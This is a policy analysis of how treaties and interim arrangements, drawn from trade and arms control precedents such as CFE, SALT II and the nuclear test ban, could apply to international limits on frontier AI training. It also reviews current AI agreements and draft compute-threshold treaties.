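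The bills also differ from the 1934 trade law, which authorised the president both to make agreements with other countries and to carry them out at home. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe cover only the second of these powers. A president could still conclude an executive agreement and use the new powers to fulfil it, but the agreement would have a stronger legal basis if Congress had authorised it in advance and limited its contents.

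### Why company pledges are not a substitute

The White House has so far preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These steps may well make the companies safer, but they don't limit how fast or how far anyone develops AI.

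On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

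The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed on something, because similar public statements are not enough. If rivals signed a pledge to train smaller models or release them later, the legal risk would be much greater, since customers could argue that the companies had agreed to withhold a better product. Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve voluntary arrangements that might otherwise break antitrust law, but approval requires a formal procedure and depends on the Act's renewal.

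A limit imposed by law avoids most of this difficulty, because a developer that obeys a federal statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. Other countries can also rely on it more than on a company's pledge, which the company can abandon when a competitor pulls ahead and which its government may have no legal means of enforcing. The government could enforce a statutory limit, and under a provisionally applied treaty it would have a duty to its partners to do so.

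## Have arms control treaties worked before or without entry into force?

Arms control treaties have worked before entry into force when every important state had already agreed to carry them out. When one had not, the others usually got some restraint and some monitoring, but no right to inspect the state that worried them most.

Arms control treaties are a closer model than the GATT for limits on AI. An exporter soon notices when a customs officer charges too much, and the exporter's government can raise a duty in return. But a government can break an arms treaty in secret, and nobody can undo a weapons test or take back what the testers learned from it. States therefore care more about inspection in arms control than in trade, and are less willing to limit themselves while a rival is not bound.

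### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, and all of them had to ratify it before it could enter into force. The Soviet Union broke up before that happened, and eight of its successors took its place, raising the number of states to 29.

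The CFE states used provisional application twice. Under the *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990), they started a joint consultative group, exchanges of information and some preparations for inspections on the day of signature. They did not provisionally apply the article that gave them the right to inspect or the articles that set the limits. The protocol was to last 12 months unless all the states extended it, and it would end for everyone if one state announced it would not join the treaty. It was still running in July 1992.

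By then 26 states, holding more than 90 per cent of the weapons the treaty covered, had ratified it. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan could not finish ratifying before a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the talks, proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. Government lawyers in Washington rejected the idea at first, and the administration got leading senators to approve it before approaching other governments.

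The *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) applied every provision of the treaty from 17 July, for 120 days or until the treaty entered into force. All 29 states agreed to this on 10 July, including the three that had not ratified the treaty. Deadlines that the treaty counted from its entry into force would run from 17 July instead, even after provisional application ended, so a state could not keep its tanks longer by ratifying late.

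Inspections started on the first day, when a Canadian team arrived in Russia, which did not deposit its ratification until September. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the treaty began with 120 days of especially frequent inspections so that states could check what the others had declared. NATO countries planned 251 inspections for those 120 days. American teams carried out 44 of their 45 planned inspections, in nine countries, and cancelled the other because of unrest in Georgia. One of the 44, in Belarus, was a challenge inspection, meaning a visit outside the sites a host has declared. Inspectors could enter buildings, but their escorts could refuse them any doorway less than two metres wide, because none of the weapons the treaty limited would fit through it.

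The last three states deposited their ratifications in October. The treaty entered into force on 9 November, 115 days into the 120, so nearly all of the first inspection period fell under provisional application. The treaty later failed for other reasons. A note to the text of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) records Russia's announcement in July 2007 that it would suspend its obligations. Russia withdrew completely in November 2023.

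### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria accepted inspections even faster, but under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The Convention had been in force since 1997 but would not bind a new member for thirty days, and Syria declared that it would apply the Convention provisionally until then.

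The declaration covered the whole Convention, including the duties to destroy chemical weapons and admit inspectors. On 27 September the Convention's executive council set Syria a much tighter schedule than the Convention required, and the UN Security Council made that schedule binding. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and Syrian workers began destroying equipment under their supervision on 6 October, eight days before the Convention entered into force for Syria. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

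Provisional application only partly explains Syria's disarmament. Syria was trying to avoid air strikes, and the Security Council's resolution would have required it to admit inspectors anyway. The Convention's organisation also already had trained inspectors, which a new treaty would not have. The disarmament was also incomplete. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after 2013, while Syria was a full party to the Convention.

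### New START and SALT II

The United States and Russia left a gap in their nuclear inspections although both wanted them to continue. Their 1991 strategic weapons treaty, START, expired on 5 December 2009, and they did not sign its successor, New START, until 8 April 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The two presidents promised to keep working in the spirit of START in the meantime, but inspectors lost their right to visit when it expired.

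Only some of New START's provisions applied from signature, mostly to help the two sides prepare. They did not include the right to inspect, which began sixty days after entry into force, or the main limits, which the two countries had seven years to meet. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and inspections resumed that April after a break of about 16 months. They became routine, and by October of the treaty's second year the Americans had made 14 of the 18 visits allowed that year and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Inspections stopped again in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

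An earlier treaty, SALT II, never entered into force. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 18 June 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on missiles that carried several warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

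The United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of SALT II's limits as a political commitment, without applying the treaty provisionally. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985, when a new American missile submarine was about to take the country over one of the limits, Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older submarine.

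The Soviet Union never scrapped the roughly 250 launchers and bombers needed to get down to SALT II's limit of 2,250, arguing that the treaty was not in force. The United States instead treated the 2,504 that the Soviets had in 1979 as their ceiling, and later accused them of exceeding it. Each side checked the other mainly with satellites, since the treaty provided no on-site inspections. Reagan also accused the Soviets of testing a forbidden new missile and of encrypting test data. He announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of its limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

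The informal arrangement lasted beyond the end of 1985, when SALT II would have expired even if it had entered into force. It probably kept both arsenals smaller than they would otherwise have been. But the two governments had no procedure for settling the accusations of cheating, and either could abandon the limits by announcing it.

### The test ban and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force thirty years later. It is the longest-running case and the most instructive for AI. Its first article, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids any nuclear explosion and requires each party to prevent them in places it controls.

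The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators wanted to include every country able to test a nuclear weapon. At the time this meant the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and three countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). Instead of naming these eight, the negotiators used a neutral criterion and listed every state that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors.

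This criterion covered all eight, but it also gave a veto to countries such as Peru, Bangladesh and Switzerland. Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that 35 of the 44 countries had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Requiring them to ratify therefore added very little.

The United States had proposed that, once all the nuclear powers had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference to decide whether to waive the remaining ratifications. Britain did not support a waiver, and the final text has none. *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson 2018, written in 2013) names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the most vocal supporters of the strict condition. The treaty provides only for regular conferences on how to speed up ratification.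 Governments held the fourteenth in 2025.

The condition was unpromising from the start. India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign the treaty as it stood, but the negotiators still put India on the list. India then blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. So other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States.

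Several of the nine are waiting for another state to ratify first. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. (Johnson writes that a majority voted in favour, which is wrong.) Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered going first, but thought Washington would accept the concession without ratifying in return. Indian officials saw no point in a new debate until the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had tied its position to India's. The list was meant to protect each state from being bound before its rivals, but it also gave each of them a reason to wait.

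### Why nobody applied it provisionally

The CFE Treaty also needed every state on its list to ratify, but the states got around that condition within a few weeks by applying the treaty provisionally. All 29 governments wanted the treaty, and three of them needed more time to ratify it. Most of the nine states whose ratification the test ban still needs have had decades to ratify, and they have not consented to be bound in any form. The states that have ratified the test ban could agree now to apply it among themselves, but India and the United States would be as free to test as before.

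According to *The future of the CTBT*, an opinion column in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, many states discussed provisional application of the CTBT during the negotiations as a way to stop a handful of others from exercising a veto. But supporters of the strict condition for entry into force wanted the list of states that had to ratify to provide that veto, and starting early without India would have defeated the list's purpose.

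Carlson examined the idea again in 2019, along with a new treaty, an amendment and an agreement to waive the list. He thought that each would need a consensus among the ratifying states to be politically workable, and that they were unlikely to reach one. He also worried that the United States, which pays about a fifth of the test ban organisation's costs, might reduce its contribution if the others went ahead without it.

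The gain would also be modest, because most of the ratifying states have already renounced nuclear weapons. Provisional application would place a full legal duty on Britain and France, and would have bound Russia before it withdrew its ratification. It could also allow inspections, but only in states that had agreed to them, and most past and possible future test sites are elsewhere.

Carlson's more modest suggestion was that willing states apply only Article I, the test ban itself. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 offers a precedent. A United Nations survey of treaty practice shows that a state ratifying that convention could declare that it would provisionally apply only the first paragraph of Article 1, which bans using, making and transferring anti-personnel mines. Carlson hoped that a growing group of states applying the test ban this way would put pressure on the others. It might, but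 the others have already resisted thirty years of pressure from more than 170 ratifying states.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began building the system to verify the ban before the treaty entered into force. They set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, less than two months after the treaty opened for signature, and its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. It now has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

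The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it enters into force, which gave the Commission a legal reason to build the network early. The Commission can't keep hundreds of instruments in working order without running them, so the network it built as preparation has become a permanent service.

The CTBT's monitoring system is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth group samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories had been certified by the end of 2025. Another eight stations were complete but not yet certified, and work on 13 had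 not started.

The data go to a centre in Vienna, which sends every signatory the location, time and size of a suspicious event within hours. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. In 2016 the UN Security Council recognised that the monitoring system contributes to regional stability even though the treaty has not entered into force.

Some of the states blocking the treaty take part in its monitoring. The Commission certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025 and renewed the certification of an American radionuclide station. Hosting a station is a small commitment for a government and gives it access to everyone else's data, while ratification would limit what it could do with its weapons. India is an exception because it withdrew the stations it was due to host.

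The arrangement has weaknesses. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement with the Commission on its legal rights there, such as exemption from customs duties on equipment, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. A provisional organisation can run for decades, but its members have to keep choosing to pay for it. Many stations are reaching the end of their planned lives, and the Commission has put off replacing expensive equipment. For 2026 and 2027, its members agreed to a budget with no increase for inflation.

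### The inspections that cannot take place

Koplow (2017) noted in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* that much of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's machinery was already operating provisionally, but some key elements had to wait for entry into force. The most important is on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to request an inspection of a suspected test site. If at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They will be able to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces, signs of underground collapse and aftershocks, and later they may be able to drill.

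None of this is possible now, and states cannot use the treaty's formal procedure for demanding an explanation from another state. The Commission can only practise, as it did in a large field exercise in Jordan in 2014. Namibia agreed to host the next one in 2026.

Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes the data from the test ban network and other civilian seismic stations as inconclusive. Distant instruments may miss a very small explosion or fail to distinguish it from an earthquake or a chemical blast. If the treaty had been in force, inspectors could have looked for evidence on the ground, although a request made more than five years after the event would have come too late for short-lived traces.

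The dispute has already affected policy. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, conducts such tests, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Russia and China denied Trump's claim that they had been testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

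No government had openly resumed nuclear explosions by 9 October 2026, when Kimball spoke. On 30 September, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites while the treaty is not in force. Campaigners first proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed it as premature.

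### Are bans easier to start early than inspections?

| Case | What applied early | On-site inspections during the interim | Length of the interim | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty, first protocol | Information exchange, consultation, preparations | None under the treaty | 20 months | Provisional application of the whole treaty |
| CFE Treaty, 1992 agreement | Whole treaty | Yes, from the first day | 115 days | Entry into force |
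| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria | Whole convention | Yes, after 17 days | 30 days | Entry into force for Syria |
| New START | Mostly preparatory provisions | None | 10 months | Entry into force |
| SALT II | Most limits, as policy only | None | About 7 years | The United States exceeded a limit |
| Test ban treaty | National promises not to test; monitoring network | None | 30 years so far | Continuing |

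Before a treaty enters into force, governments seem more willing to follow its prohibitions than to admit foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of SALT II without inspections, and the nuclear powers that signed the test ban have openly respected it without accepting inspections. The Mine Ban Convention let states apply its main prohibition early. Following a prohibition usually requires no new institution and often no new law. A government can also resume the banned activity if its rivals cheat, but it cannot take back what inspectors have already seen.

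But the CFE Treaty and Syria are clear counterexamples, and both involved more intrusive inspection than anything in SALT II. In each case the inspected state had already accepted the whole treaty, by choice or under threat, and expected to be fully bound within months. Inspectors were also ready. NATO countries had trained their teams while they waited for ratification, and the chemical weapons inspectors had sixteen years of experience. Inspection can start early under those conditions, but it is much harder when a state has not decided whether to join, because the state would be giving away information about its forces under a treaty it might never accept.

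The cases also show that some kinds of checking can start before a ban is binding. The CFE states exchanged information about their forces for 20 months before any limits applied, and China hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban without having ratified it. The International Law Commission likewise mentions clauses that set up monitoring bodies as provisions that states may want to apply early. Governments resist entry to sensitive sites more than monitoring in general.

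The record of restraint is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the restraint required little sacrifice. By the time the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, four years before the test ban treaty, it had carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 tests and had other ways of maintaining its weapons. When a treaty required a government to give up something it already had, as SALT II required of the Soviet Union, the government did not do so before the treaty entered into force. A cap on frontier AI would fall between these two cases, because developers would not have to destroy anything but would have to stop work they are doing now and consider extremely valuable.

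### Short interims and open-ended ones

The two interim periods with a fixed end, the CFE agreement's in 1992 and Syria's thirty days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both led to full legal obligations on time. The test ban treaty's interim period has no end date, and the number of required ratifications still missing has risen from eight to nine since 2019. An open-ended interim period lets a government put off its decision indefinitely while other governments get used to an arrangement that nearly works.

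Much of this difference probably reflects what the governments knew when they chose the terms. The CFE states set a 120-day limit because the last three ratifications were close. The same limit on the test ban in 1996 would not have persuaded India to sign, and would more likely have left the monitoring network without a legal basis in early 1997, before the Commission could build it.

Fixed dates can also slip. The first CFE protocol was meant to last 12 months but lasted 20. Informal observance of SALT II continued for almost a year after the treaty's expiry date, until a political decision ended it. Open-ended interim arrangements don't always decay either. The GATT lasted 48 years, and the test ban network is better now than at any time in its first decade. Members of the GATT benefited from its tariff cuts every day, and the network gives its members data. SALT II gave each side only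 the other's restraint, which became less valuable as each accused the other of cheating.

The same choice arises for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on the computing power used in training might end. Finke thinks a fixed term followed by a vote on renewal is easy to verify, has good precedents and could serve as a stopgap while governments work out better conditions. But if developers expected the cap to lapse, they could spend the interim preparing for a rush of larger training runs, and companies would know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

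The CFE agreement suggests a partial answer to the first problem. The deadline for cutting weapons was counted from 17 July, so the 120-day interim period did not postpone the treaty's main duties. An AI agreement could similarly count the deadlines for its later, harder duties from the first day of the interim period, so that a government would gain nothing by delaying ratification. This would work only for governments that intended to ratify.

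## Which AI agreements exist or have been drafted, and when would they bind?

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force limits the development of frontier AI. Governments have signed a treaty on AI and human rights, but it still lacks most of the ratifications it needs. They have also made several political commitments, which could take effect at once because they create no legal duties. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit training runs, but no government has adopted one.

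| Instrument | Who has agreed | Legally binding? | What starts it | Provisional application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Yes, once in force, for those that ratify | Five ratifications, including three member states | No clause on it |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | United States and China | No | The two governments setting it up | Not needed |
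| Statement on human control of military AI (November 2026) | United States and China | No | The leaders' announcement | Not needed |
| San Francisco Declaration on supply chains (November 2026) | Ten governments | No | Signature | Not needed |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention has a low threshold for entry into force, requiring ratification by five signatories, at least three of them member states (Council of Europe, 2024). It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

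The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Nobody else had done so by 23 October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including three member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. It is not yet in force, although some websites say it is.

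The EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 and ratified it 20 months later. The European Parliament cleared the way for ratification by giving its consent, with 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the vote as approval of the signature, which had already taken place.

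A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries among the 21 signatories. That count is correct only if the EU's signature stands for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, and any three of them would satisfy that part of the condition, with San Marino counting the same as the United Kingdom.

No single state can therefore stop the convention from entering into force, which avoids the main fault of the nuclear test ban treaty. But the convention could enter into force without the United States, which signed in 2024 and has not ratified. Until it ratifies, the United States has only a signatory's duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

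China could not sign the convention, which was open only to the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and the other states that had helped to draft it. After entry into force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees, so any one party could keep China out.

The final clauses do not mention provisional application. The signatories could still agree to it in a separate document, as the GATT governments did. This would give them little control over frontier AI, because Article 3 excludes most of what an interim AI treaty would cover.

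The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training the most capable model in the world, and the convention would normally apply only once the company made it available.

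Despite its exclusion for research, the convention requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that have come up in research. This may be the convention's most useful provision for frontier AI.

The rules for companies vary between parties. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other private activity, but it can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union.

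Each party sets up its own independent bodies to check compliance and must send a first report to the other parties within two years. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. A party can leave with three to four months' notice, compared with sixty days under the GATT.

The preamble describes the convention as a framework that further instruments may supplement, so governments could add a protocol on frontier AI. They would have to decide how to handle defence and unreleased models, and they would be building on a treaty that China did not help write.

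### What the United States and China have promised

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards, their governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News reported that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

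Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The governments would have to settle which decisions are major, and whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise the system that selects targets. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

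The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November does not contain the commitment on military AI. Its four points, as printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil, the limits of international criminal courts, and nuclear weapons. The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

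All the American and Chinese commitments on AI are political rather than legally binding. To decide whether a document is binding, lawyers look at its wording and circumstances for signs that the governments meant to create legal duties. Its title does not settle the question. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted. The American and Soviet governments set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 through a memorandum of understanding that entered into force on the day they signed it.

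The September announcements show few such signs. Each government issued its own statement, and they mostly announced plans to set something up or keep talking. The Shenzhen statement is a shared principle with no stated means of carrying it out. Neither government could therefore take countermeasures if the other ignored these promises. The State Department's monthly reports to Congress may eventually show how Washington classifies them.

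Provisional application adds nothing to commitments like these, because they contain no legal duties that could take effect early. The hotline is the more useful precedent. An incident channel requires so little of each side that the two governments could set it up through a short binding agreement that took effect on signature, without first changing their laws.

None of the commitments limits how capable AI may become. The incident channel would presumably be used after something had gone wrong, and the military principle concerns how armed forces use AI. Both governments could honour their promises while their developers kept training larger models. Still, the talks give them a place to discuss limits, which they would need before agreeing on any. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level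 contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

### The supply-chain pact

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports left out Singapore and so counted only nine signatories in total.

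The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to make the supply chains behind AI more secure, including those for minerals, energy, infrastructure and chips. The signatories agreed to identify critical infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and to coordinate its protection, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. They also promised to guard AI technology more closely where its theft or illegal transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage.

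Jacob Helberg, the American official leading the initiative, said the partners had agreed to treat the security of this technology as a shared responsibility. He expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

This agreement is also a political commitment. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called it a "political pact" in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which was meant as criticism but is accurate as a legal description.

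The declaration unites ten governments around frontier technology, but its purpose is nearly the opposite of an interim AI treaty's. The signatories want to keep sensitive technology away from rivals, and they have not promised to limit their own developers. The group could still become important to a treaty, because Japan and South Korea make equipment and components that advanced chips depend on. But a pact directed at China is an awkward basis for an agreement that China is supposed to join. In November the American government was pursuing both within the same two weeks.

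### Draft treaties and their thresholds

Researchers and campaigners have made most of the proposals to limit AI by treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those published since 2023 and proposes another, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

Most of the proposals regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can detect and count the specialised chips used for training because only a few suppliers make them. The proposals set very different thresholds for regulation. In the review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose the lowest threshold and the campaign group PauseAI proposes the highest,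 while Tolga Bilge and a group led by Robert Trager suggest figures in between. The table also includes two government measures and a later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

| Proposal or law | Regulation starts at (operations) | Stricter rule for larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Only an international consortium may go above 10²⁴ |
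| MIRI draft | 10²² | Ban above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory above 10²³; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None reported |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | None reported |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None reported |
| Biden's executive order (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | None reported |

The highest threshold among the five proposals is ten thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. The thresholds also have different consequences. A company that crossed the one in Biden's order only had to report to the government, while crossing the upper one in the MIRI draft would be illegal.

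Any fixed threshold will also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to their treaty to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers have suggested reviews every couple of months. An outdated limit on training would do much more harm than the GATT's outdated trade shares did, because developers could build steadily more capable models without crossing it.

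The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow large models, but above a threshold developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues wanted to combine measures that governments could introduce immediately with a structure that could change as research advanced.

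That makes it easier for governments to accept than a ban, since they would not have to agree in advance that development should stop. Much would then depend on the audits, and according to the review, the available tests are weak. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm.

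With tests this uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal. One researcher in the review, Righetti, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests persuasive enough to justify a pause. His example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe. If tests were inconclusive, development would continue if governments had to prove danger, but stop if developers had to prove safety. A treaty would have to assign the burden of proof in advance, because a disputed model might be in use long before anyone ruled on it.

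The institutes would also need new powers, and the American institute would gain them only if Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI Act. The review lists institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. China would have to accept decisions from a network in which it had no institute, or the network would have to add a Chinese one.

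### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Their agreement would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and the council could admit other powerful states later. The drafters wanted few parties to have a say in amendments so that the rules could change quickly.

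MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Some models had already exceeded the upper limit when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much computation.

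To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, supported by cameras and other instruments. They could check an operator's declarations by rerunning a sample of the declared work. If inspectors could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence facilities could have less intrusive checks.

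Members could keep using their chips under supervision, which gives governments a reason to join. The drafters compare this arrangement with nuclear safeguards, under which states without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials and facilities if they accept inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras as part of these safeguards and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

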